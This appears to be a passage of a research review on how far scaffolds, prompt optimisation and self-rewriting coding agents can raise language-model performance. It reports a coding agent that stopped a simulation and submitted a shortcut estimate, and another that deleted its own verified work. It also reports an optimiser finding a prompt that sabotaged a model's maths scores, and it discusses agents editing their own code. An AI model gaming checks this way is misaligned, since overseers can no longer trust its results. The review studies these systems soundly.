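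A vote among several agents could do better than any one of them if their errors were independent. In Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment, 30 workers attempted the same 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The workers were five runs each of six setups, each combining one of two Claude models with one of three kinds of feedback. On average, a worker failed 36% of the tasks. If the workers had failed independently, at least half of them would have failed together on about four tasks. They did so on 23, including at least one that all 30 failed. A majority vote would therefore have failed 42% of the time.

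The vote appears to do worse than the average worker, but the difference could be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers looked at each Claude model separately. The pool also had little variety, since all the workers came from one company and the differences in feedback had no detectable effect. Nobody has yet run the same test with workers from several companies.

Other data suggest that the benefit of mixing models is limited because different models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's analysis, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models improved results by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues went unsolved by all 175 agent systems whose results were public.

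Choosing the best answer works without a majority, but it needs a good verifier. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best of k workers' answers reaches the best single worker's ceiling and no higher, and they conclude that developers should upgrade the model before adding more agents. The proof is narrow because it defines a ceiling as the highest quality a worker reaches on *any* task. If one worker solves half of a benchmark and another solves the other half, a perfect verifier gets 100% from the pair without raising either worker's ceiling. In practice, the limit comes from workers failing on the same tasks, which might change with future models.

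### Whether a scaffold can only select

One argument for a ceiling is that a scaffold can only select from what the model could already produce. This is true of a scaffold that only retries, but this limit rules out very little, because a model that could produce any text by chance has 100% coverage with unlimited attempts.

In practice, cost limits repeated sampling. On average, the first success takes 1/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At the 0.72 cents per attempt that Brown and colleagues report for DeepSeek's model on SWE-bench Lite, a success costs 36 cents when p is 0.02 and $7,200 when p is one in a million. Errors by the verifier may well become the limit before cost does. If it accepts just one in every 10,000 wrong answers, it will pass about 100 wrong answers for every right one when p is one in a million.

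The argument is even weaker against scaffolds that do more than retry, because they can change p, the model's chance of succeeding on a task. That chance depends partly on the model's instructions, tools and information, all of which a scaffold can change.

Splitting a task into steps that can be checked separately can raise the limits on repeated sampling. Suppose a job has five steps, the model gets each one right 46% of the time, and a test can check each step. One attempt at the whole job succeeds about 2% of the time, so ten full attempts succeed at least once about 19% of the time. If the agent instead makes up to ten attempts at each step before moving on, it does no more work and succeeds 99% of the time. Splitting the job also raises the limit set by the checker. If tests accept 5% of wrong answers, an accepted answer to the whole job is right about 30% of the time. With equally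 good tests on every step, all five accepted steps are right about 75% of the time. This is arguably still selection, but it selects among partial answers and produces a finished job that the model would rarely have written in a single attempt. Real tasks seldom divide so neatly, and errors in one step often affect the next.

Search results change p in a more basic way. If a fix depends on a setting that appears only in a project's documentation, a search tool lets the model copy the setting instead of guessing it. Such a setting is a realistic version of the random string in Lin and Xu's proof.

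Feedback should also raise p, because an agent that sees which test failed is no longer repeating the same attempt. But there is little evidence for this in repeated coding attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave some agents nothing from their previous attempt, some the previous patch, and some the patch and the tests that still failed. They found no detectable difference, but their experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. They estimate that a proper test would need at least seven times as many tasks.

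The same arithmetic applies to an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, with proposed edits in place of answers. If 2% of its proposed edits help, and its tests accept all of those and 5% of the others, 71% of the edits it keeps are useless or harmful. Unlike a wrong answer, which spoils only one task, a bad edit stays in the scaffold and affects every later task, including the next round of edits.

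## Prompts that are rewritten automatically

The prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to rewrite, because a bad edit seldom crashes the program. Prompt optimisation searches for a prompt that makes a frozen model score higher. The optimiser has a limited number of rollouts, each of which is one run of the system on one task plus the marking. It can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2,500 different prompts of 500 tokens. Usually, a language model proposes the prompts to try.

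Two early systems, OPRO and Promptbreeder, date from 2023. OPRO shows a model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Promptbreeder keeps a population of prompts and has a model mutate both the prompts and the instructions for mutating them, so its method of improving prompts also changes. Both systems rely on scores, which measure how well a prompt works but don't explain why it fails.

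### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The optimiser in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the logs of each run as well as its score. It works on any system with at least one prompt, such as a question-answering program that has one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising the results.

1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. Score the starting system on the selection set and put it in a pool of candidates.
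2. Choose a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts, and run the candidate on three tasks from the feedback set.
3. Give a model the current prompt, the logs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The model diagnoses the failures in words and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If its score is higher, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
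5. Repeat until the rollouts run out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

Three tasks are too few to filter rewrites reliably. If a prompt succeeds half the time and a rewrite doesn't change that rate, the rewrite will still score higher on three tasks about a third of the time by luck. The selection set, with up to 300 tasks, is a much better check, but it uses most of the rollouts.

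GEPA sometimes revises a prompt other than the highest-scoring one. Suppose prompt A solves six of eight selection tasks and prompt B solves only the other two. GEPA keeps both, because each is the best on at least one task, and chooses which to revise in proportion to the number of tasks each is best on. It therefore revises A about three times as often as B. B may contain a useful instruction that A lacks, and an optimiser that revised only A might never find it.

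The starting prompt in one search system only named the inputs and asked for a query. GEPA expanded it to about a page. The new prompt includes the advice that the first search usually covers just one part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

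### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that runs each task several times and adjusts the weights to make the better runs more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Start (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several Wikipedia pages | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
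| HoVer: finding the pages needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: consulting an outside model without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: following exact rules about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics questions | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025: a mathematics contest | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

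GRPO had between 3 and 13 times as many rollouts as GEPA, but GEPA learned more from each one because GRPO received only the score, while GEPA also received written feedback, such as a list of the documents a search had missed.

The training was also limited because GRPO trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen originals. Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on only one task, a shorter version of HoVer, and found a similar gap.

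A more serious doubt is whether GRPO was working well. After 24,000 rollouts, it had gained one point on HotpotQA and three on HoVer. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025), which shares many authors with *GEPA*, GRPO raised the same model's score on a longer version of HoVer from 60.6% to 71.0%. A variant of the training method with more tuning reached 75.3%. The two papers score HoVer differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results of reinforcement learning depend a lot on the setup. The GEPA comparison is good evidence that prompts can improve with far fewer rollouts, but much weaker evidence that they reach higher scores than weight training could.

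### Where GEPA's gains stop

On IFBench, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and nothing better in the remaining 2,900 or so. Other runs improved for longer. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA reached its best results with 4 to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, so its slowest run was still improving at around 6,000 rollouts, near the end of its budget.

A greedy version of the method, which always revised the best candidate so far, found a better prompt at the first step of one run and then used the rest of its budget without improving on it. Across four tasks, the greedy version gained 6 points on average and the normal version gained 12, with the same model. Someone who saw only the greedy run might have mistaken its plateau for the limit of what the model could do.

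### What a prompt can supply

A prompt can give a model facts it lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a recent AMD chip, and when a program failed, GEPA could draw on relevant passages from technical manuals. Without GEPA or the manuals, GPT-4o's programs used 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, even with up to ten attempts at each. A single prompt from GEPA raised this to 27%, with no manual at run time. GEPA developed the prompt using the same programs it was scored on, so the prompt may suit them unusually well.

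*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) argues that training supplies knowledge of a field while prompts supply guidance for a specific task. The chip experiment suggests that prompts can also supply knowledge of a field, at least when that knowledge is short enough to write down.

Some of the largest gains come from getting a model to use an ability it already has. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) asked Llama 2 to sort iris flowers into three species. It scored 0%, although guessing would give about 33%, so it was probably not giving answers in a usable form. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 57%.

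Automatic rewriting can also make a prompt worse. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts and found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10% with no change to the weights. The prompt added trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins to the normal instructions, and the model ended most of its responses with the answer placeholder instead of a number.

A fixed prompt can't contain information that differs from task to task. It can state a project's coding rules but not today's database records, which a tool can look up. A prompt also seems unlikely to supply a skill that nobody can put into words, or a procedure too difficult for the model to follow. There are few direct tests of this.

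### What rewriting the text left unsolved

The closest test comes from the company Scale AI. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve other agents. The agents being improved all ran on GPT-4.1 mini in the main experiment, which first covered 105 runs on five benchmarks. A later version added 15 runs of GEPA. Each coding agent could score its work up to eight times.

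The starting agents averaged 50% across five benchmarks. A coding agent that could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and settings raised this to 54%. GEPA, which could edit the same things, also reached 54%. With access to the whole program, the coding agent reached 61%. This suggests that the restriction on edits limited the gains in the restricted runs, but the two 54% averages match partly by coincidence. GEPA did much better than the restricted coding agent on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and tools, and slightly worse on the other four benchmarks.

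Hardly anything helped on GPQA or MATH, which mostly test reasoning. Ursekar and colleagues varied the number of scoring passes from 2 to 32, and the results stayed between 60% and 63% on GPQA and between 89% and 90% on MATH. They conclude that the limit is the model's own ability. The experiment makes a shortage of scoring passes an unlikely explanation, but a better optimiser might have found improvements, and the agent had little room to gain on MATH, where it started at 87%. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA raised the same model from 49% to 59% on AIME 2025. That contest has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that prompts can sometimes help with hard mathematics.

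### Prompts that fit the wrong tasks or the wrong model

An optimiser chooses prompts by their scores on a particular set of tasks, and the gains may not carry over to others. In one VeRO run, the score on MATH rose from 78% to 92% on the tasks used for selection, but the test score didn't show the improvement. IFBench is a harder case because its test uses kinds of rules that are absent from the training tasks. A version of GEPA that also merges prompts from different candidates lowered Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 37% before optimisation to 28%.

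Agrawal and colleagues found that the better optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts. Longer prompts may generalise worse because they have more room for details that matter only in training. But the longest prompts came from MIPROv2, an older optimiser that fills its prompts with worked examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of the method.

Gains can carry over to a different model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself, although half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA. Ursekar and colleagues took agents that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini and ran them with other models. Of 12 combinations of task and model, 8 improved, 3 got worse and 1 stayed the same. The only two large gains were on a simulated customer-service task,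 where GPT-4.1 gained 24 points and Sonnet 4.5 gained 22. A stronger model therefore doesn't always make an optimised scaffold redundant, although Sonnet 4.5 lost 5 points on GPQA.

*VERSE* (2026) offers an explanation for such uneven results, though it concerns whole harnesses rather than prompts alone. Ten harnesses evolved for one model gave almost no benefit on average when run with another. One that did transfer had a proper file-editing tool, which avoided mistakes that many models make when they edit files through a shell. Fixes for habits particular to one small model didn't transfer.

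### Optimising prompts and weights together

Soylu and colleagues' method, BetterTogether, first finds worked examples that improve the prompts, then trains the model's weights on its own successful runs, and then optimises the prompts again. They tested it with three small models on HotpotQA, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and the iris task.

Soylu and colleagues found that one round of prompt optimisation raised the average score on HotpotQA and GSM8K from 33.2% to 44.1%, while a second round left it at 43.8%. Training the weights between the two rounds brought the score to 44.9%, only slightly above the plateau. Some combination of prompt and weight changes gave the best result in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, though no single order was consistently best. The team says it doesn't yet understand why both steps matter.

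This may be partly because better prompts produce better training data. With its original prompt, Llama 2 got no irises right, so it had no successful runs to learn from. Ziems and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning, which has little to reinforce if a model rarely succeeds. They tested two models of about eight billion parameters on three tasks, again training only adapters.

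| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 66.3% |
| Prompts only (MIPROv2) | 70.0% |
| Weights only (GRPO) | 71.2% |
| Prompts, then weights | 73.4% |

Training the weights took 18.7 hours on two processors, while optimizing the prompts took 1.4 hours on one. That is about 27 times as much processor time for an extra 1.2 points. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods fix some of the same problems. For example, in the runs that Ziems and colleagues read, GRPO had trained the model to write search queries as keywords instead of full sentences, which an instruction in the prompt could also have achieved.

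A better prompt optimiser may leave less for training to add. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) repeated some of the BetterTogether sequences with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Its optimiser reached 87.8% after one round of prompt optimisation. It reached 87.9% after two rounds, and also after training followed by prompt optimisation. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs.

Other recent methods repeatedly update both the prompts and the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses GEPA to find a varied set of prompts for the current model, trains the weights with those prompts, then runs GEPA again on the updated model. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) evolves the prompts while the weights are being trained and uses the same runs to improve both.

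### Coding agents that favour the prompt

The coding agents in VeRO could change any part of the program, but they kept changing the prompt. After the first round, the variety of their changes fell sharply, and more than half of the attempts in each round included a prompt change. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the agents fall back on prompts when more ambitious changes fail. On the three tasks that depend on tools, the best version usually appeared before the halfway point.

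More scoring passes didn't always help. On GAIA, the score rose from 12% with 2 passes to 20% with 8, but was 17% with 32. That drop is about two of the 87 test questions, so it may be noise. On the customer-service task, the score was still rising at 32 passes, which Ursekar and colleagues attribute to steady improvements to its tools.

One comparison used two agents that ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. The simple agent had a 25-line prompt and four tools, and scored 19.5% on GAIA. The other, which people had built with more care, had a 140-line prompt, six better tools and more turns per task, and scored 43.7%. The largest gain from automatic optimisation was 11.5 points for the simple agent and 6.9 for the other. The simple agent's best score was about 31%, well below the other agent's score before optimisation.

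## Agents that rewrite their own tools and workflows

When Ursekar and colleagues let a coding agent change another agent's whole program instead of only its prompts, the average gain rose from 4 points to 11. In several other systems, a coding agent edits its own program.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007 as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. In practice, nobody can prove this about a real agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead let the agent change its code and then tested it on coding tasks.

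Their run on SWE-bench Verified started from a deliberately simple agent with a short prompt, a shell and a file editor. The editor could only show or overwrite a whole file, so changing one line of a 900-line file meant writing out all 900 lines. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen. The run repeated these steps for 80 iterations.

1. Pick a parent from the archive, the collection of all working versions so far.
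2. Give the parent's code and the log of a task it failed to a second model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request.
3. Have the parent carry out the request in its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child agent doesn't have to outperform its parent to enter the archive. A version with a useful but clumsy new tool can stay there until a later version fixes the tool. Of the child agents, 51% could still edit code.

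The rule for picking parents favours versions that score well and have few children. If α is a version's score, as a fraction, and n is the number of its working children, its chance of being the next parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

A version that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. A version that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be picked. A childless version that scores 20% gets 0.05, so it is less likely to be picked than either but still can be.

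Scoring 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so the system tests in stages. Every new version attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. Only a version that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. Even so, a run takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000.

The model o1, rather than the agent, chooses what to improve, and it sees the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task when it does so. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that the agent had memorised answers to particular tests. The agent also can't change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

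### What the edits did and when they helped

The best version solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, attempted the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark probably means some edits happened to suit those 50 tasks.

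Some edits fixed obvious handicaps. The agent changed its editor to let it show a range of lines and replace a single passage. Other edits changed the workflow. One made the agent start again if its proposed fix was empty or changed only test files, up to three attempts in all. Later edits had the agent produce several solutions and ask a model to choose the best.

Part of the gain therefore comes from extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better versions cost more per task than the starting agent, but none of their experiments measures how much of the 30-point gain comes from retrying.

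The best version appeared in the last 24 iterations of the run. It descends from a version that the agent wrote at iteration 56 and that scored worse than its own parent. Many of the later improvements descend from version 24, which dates from the first third of the run. The run ended on schedule, and Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer one would have found more. They also write that the underlying model's abilities inherently limit the system. That may well be true, but this run isn't evidence for it, because the agent was still improving on its best score near the end.

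### Plateaus below what the model could reach

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the search with the same models.

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

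When the starting agent made every edit, scores rose in the early iterations and then tapered off. The full system reached 50% with the same model, so the search caused this plateau, as it did for the greedy version of GEPA. A better search might pass 50%, so that score isn't necessarily a ceiling either.

The search without an archive hardly improved. If an edit damages the agent but leaves it able to change code, every later version inherits the damage, and the damaged agent has to repair itself.

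With a fixed improver, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the gain didn't depend on the agent getting better at editing itself. The remaining gain is some evidence that it did get better, as is the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full system and 33% with the fixed improver. But the comparison is uneven, because the full run cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 that Zhang and colleagues report for the fixed-improver run. On Polyglot, the 10-point difference is five tasks. Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of the reduced versions.

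### The evolved scaffold around other models

If the edits only suited one model, they would be of little use after the next release. Zhang and colleagues swapped other models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent from each run.

| Benchmark | Model doing the tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
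| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor when both ran in the starting agent but much better when both ran in the evolved one, so the starting scaffold was limiting the newer model.

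The results on Polyglot are nearly the opposite. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of o3-mini, the unedited starting agent scored 32.0%, slightly more than the o3-mini agent reached after 80 iterations of editing. Switching to the evolved agent added only about one point for either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, which seems generous. A Polyglot task mostly involves writing one file from scratch, so an editor that overwrites whole files is less of a handicap there. The starting agent may have caused problems for o3-mini that the Claude models never had.

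That trouble, whatever it was, could be fixed without a search on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% of the agent that evolved there. The Polyglot agent, however, scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only a little above the starting agent's 20.0%.

### Fifteen rounds of the Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports the score after every round, which makes its run the easiest to study. The agent also ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for a reasoning helper. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and implements it. Half of a version's ranking depends on benchmark scores and half on cost and speed. The 15 rounds cost about $7,000.

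On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent started at 17% and reached 53%.

| Rounds | Best score so far | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | |
| 1–5 | 38% | 21 points |
| 6–10 | 47% | 9 points |
| 11–15 | 53% | 6 points |

The first third of the run produced 58% of the gain, and each later third added less than the one before. The gains also shrink when measured by the average number of tasks attempted per failure, which rose from 1.20 to 1.61, 1.89 and then 2.13. The cap on a percentage score therefore doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

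The agent's score rose much less smoothly than the table suggests. It reached 38% in round 4 and didn't beat that in the next four rounds. It reached 47% in round 9 and again didn't improve for four rounds, falling to 27% in round 13 before rising to 53% in round 14. Anyone who had stopped the run after round 8 could have reported a plateau at 38%.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent started with an editor that could only overwrite files and soon wrote one that changes selected lines. In round 9, it added a tool that analyses the structure of the code, instead of searching the text, to find where a name is defined. Robeyns and colleagues credit this tool with improvements on several tasks.

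It is hard to tell whether the agent was still improving at the end. From round 9 on, its scores were 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51%. With 50 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about 7 points, so all of these scores except the 27% are consistent with an agent that had stopped improving at about 48%, but also with one that was still improving slowly.

Scores on the other tests rose less, from 65% to 71% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming questions, and from 82% to 91% on a test of file editing.

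The agent barely improved in a separate run on reasoning questions from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The starting agent averaged 76% across the two, while o3-mini alone, set to think for longer, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. In many attempts, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini and returned its answer. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components, meant to make the model reason step by step, interrupted reasoning that it already did well. Ursekar and colleagues likewise found that scaffold changes had almost no effect on GPQA or MATH scores.

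### Stopping an agent from spoiling its own work

The newer models in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) start from a much higher score. The system edits a coding agent that starts with a shell as its only tool. One copy of GPT-5.4 attempts each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice, a second writes a report on what went wrong, and a third edits the harness. With every edit, the third copy has to list the tasks the edit should fix and those it might break. The system checks these predictions in the next round and undoes edits that didn't work.

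Over ten rounds and 32 hours, the score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, or 13 more successes in the 178 attempts made each round. The score improved in rounds 2, 5, 6 and 8, with the largest jump, from 73.0% to 77.0%, in round 8. Rounds 9 and 10 brought no improvement, but the Self-Improving Coding Agent twice went four rounds without a record before setting a new one, so two rounds without improvement are weak evidence of a plateau.

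Half of the eight edits in the four winning rounds protect finished work from the agent. The other half mainly deal with long-running commands, shortcuts and weak checks. In one task, the agent must write a program that renders a scene as an image. In both round 4 attempts, the agent produced a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up, even though the harness already included advice against destroying finished work. For round 5, the editing agent changed the shell tool so that it records which files have passed a final check and blocks their deletion. Both attempts then succeeded.

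Another task requires a long statistical simulation. For five rounds, the agent estimated the answer by a shortcut, stopped the real simulation before it finished and submitted the estimate. The marking program then ran the unfinished simulation script and got about 10^19 instead of the correct value of about 2.9. An edit for round 6 added middleware, code that runs automatically between the model's turns, to detect such shortcuts and warn the model. The agent succeeded in both attempts in each of rounds 6 through 10.

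The model could evidently already do the hard part of both tasks. The editing agent has instructions to look for tasks that one attempt solves and another fails, and to make the successful approach the default, which encourages edits of this kind. Gains from these edits should run out once the agent reliably solves whatever it can already solve sometimes, unless new tools also let it solve new tasks.

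Lin and colleagues tested each evolved part by adding it alone to the starting agent. The memory file raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 gained with the complete harness. Several parts push the agent to recheck its work before finishing, so together they waste time on repeated checks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with only the evolved memory file and 53.3% with the complete harness.

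A scaffold can level off without reaching any limit of the model when its edits each solve a real problem but interfere with one another. The editing agent is bad at predicting this interference. About a third of the fixes it predicted happened, five times as many as random guessing would achieve, but it was much worse at predicting damage. Of the 43 tasks it said its edits might break, only 5 broke, while 40 tasks it had not named did.

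Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a better harness and to score it, so the 77.0% is probably a little too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness barely improved on the starting agent, solving 75.6% of tasks against 75.2%, although it used 12% fewer tokens. It did better when they kept the original tasks and changed the model. DeepSeek's V4 Flash gained 10.1 points, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus 6.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1. GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 at a lower or higher reasoning setting, partly because the edits had fitted the time limits to the original setting.

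### The same loop with three other models

Lin and colleagues tested other models in a harness that GPT-5.4 had written. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own. They contrast this with Meta-Harness, where a stronger outside agent rewrites a weaker agent's harness. The three models in *Self-Harness* started with the same minimal harness, and their results on Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows.

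| Model | Tasks whose logs the model saw | Tasks whose logs it never saw |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

All three also improved on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, where overall gains ranged from 10 to 41 points.

Oddly, two of the models improved more on the tasks whose logs they never saw, probably because the system used the scores on those tasks to decide which edits to keep. The numbers are also small. All six percentages in the right-hand column fit a total of 42 attempts, which would make the gains 9, 6 and 6 extra successes. Some of the improvement is surely real, since every model improved on every benchmark, but these figures probably overstate it.

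The edits differed between models. MiniMax M2.5 tended to get stuck in long loops of tool calls, so its harness interrupts these loops and makes the agent create the required output files early. Qwen's harness discourages repeating failed commands. GLM-5's harness keeps environment settings between shell commands and moves the agent from exploring to writing code sooner. Most of these edits address recurring mistakes, so a model that makes fewer of them would presumably gain less.

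### A curve with a change of model in it

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains of any system of this kind. Its agents went from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 38.2% to 88.3% on Polyglot. But the model changed during each run. To save money, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 of the 30 rounds on SWE-bench and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10. On Polyglot, they switched halfway.

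Weng and colleagues note that progress was fastest in the middle and late parts of the run, and suggest that the archive by then held enough ideas to combine. The switch to a stronger model is at least as good an explanation. Because the model changed, the run can't show how far the agent would have improved with a frozen model.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent learns only from its own ancestors, so a useful tool in one branch never reaches another. Weng and colleagues instead pick two parents per round and show each of them the edits, logs and failures of both. For a fair comparison, they ran their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which created as many agents and changed models at the same point. It scored 56.7% on SWE-bench and 68.3% on Polyglot, 14 and 20 points below their method. So the Darwin Gödel Machine's search also misses a lot of possible improvement, even though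 it beat all three of its reduced versions.

### Whether weak starting points explain the gains

An obvious objection to all these results is that the agents began with handicaps that any competent programmer would have removed. At the time of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, OpenHands, a human-built open-source coding agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same version of Claude. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points and finished one point behind OpenHands. The Self-Improving Coding Agent started with more, including helpers and a supervisor, but it had the same crude file editor and initially scored only 17%.

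These three agents, all built mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 50%, 51% and 53%, though the 53% comes from a different and smaller set of tasks. The scores might be close because a scaffold couldn't raise this model's score much above the low fifties, or because programs and people fix the same obvious problems first and then slow down. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The objection is weaker for the run by Lin and colleagues. Their starting agent had only a shell, but it scored 69.7%, which beat two of the three human-designed harnesses in their comparison and was close to the third, OpenAI's Codex, at 71.9%. The finished harness beat Codex by 5 points overall, although Codex stayed slightly ahead on the hardest tasks. The gain was 7 points, much smaller than in the older runs. The obvious fixes may matter less now because a recent model can work around a crude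 scaffold. For instance, it can change one line of a file with a short shell command.

An agent that starts out weak should also improve quickly at first, then level off once the obvious problems are fixed. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's run roughly follows this pattern, but the other two runs with frozen models fit it less well.

| System | Rounds | Start and best score | When the best version appeared |
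|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (SWE-bench) | 80 | 20.0% → 50.0% | After round 56 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 15 | 17% → 53% | Round 14 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 10 | 69.7% → 77.0% | Round 8 |

All three found their best version in the last third of the run and ended after a set number of rounds rather than because progress had clearly stopped. But a late best score can be due to luck, and it can be only slightly higher than the previous best.

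The most direct evidence on how the starting agent affects gains is still the comparison by Ursekar and colleagues, in which a carefully built agent improved its GAIA score, but by less than a simple one did. This suggests that a weak starting agent inflates the gains but doesn't account for all of them.

A stronger test would start with the best human-built agent available, give it the same archive and the same 80 iterations, and see whether it improves at all. None of these five systems started with such an agent. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose a bare agent, because if people had already tuned the starting harness to the benchmark, they couldn't have told which gains came from their loop. That choice makes sense for showing that the loop works, but it leaves open how much such a loop could improve the agents that programmers already use.

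## Whether an agent gets better at improving itself

The scores in these runs measure how well the agent does its tasks. None directly measures the improver, which determines whether gains could accelerate. Suppose 5% of an improver's tries produce a useful edit, and each useful edit adds one point, so 100 tries add 5 points. If those edits only make the agent better at its tasks, the next 100 tries will add another 5. But if one of them also raises the improver's success rate to 10%, the next 100 tries will add 10 points, as will every 100 after that, as long as useful edits don't get harder to find.

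A coding agent that edits its own code both solves coding tasks and works on its own scaffold, so it is easy to confuse the two skills. It might get much better at fixing date bugs without getting any better at identifying what its scaffold lacks.

### An improver that works on its own code

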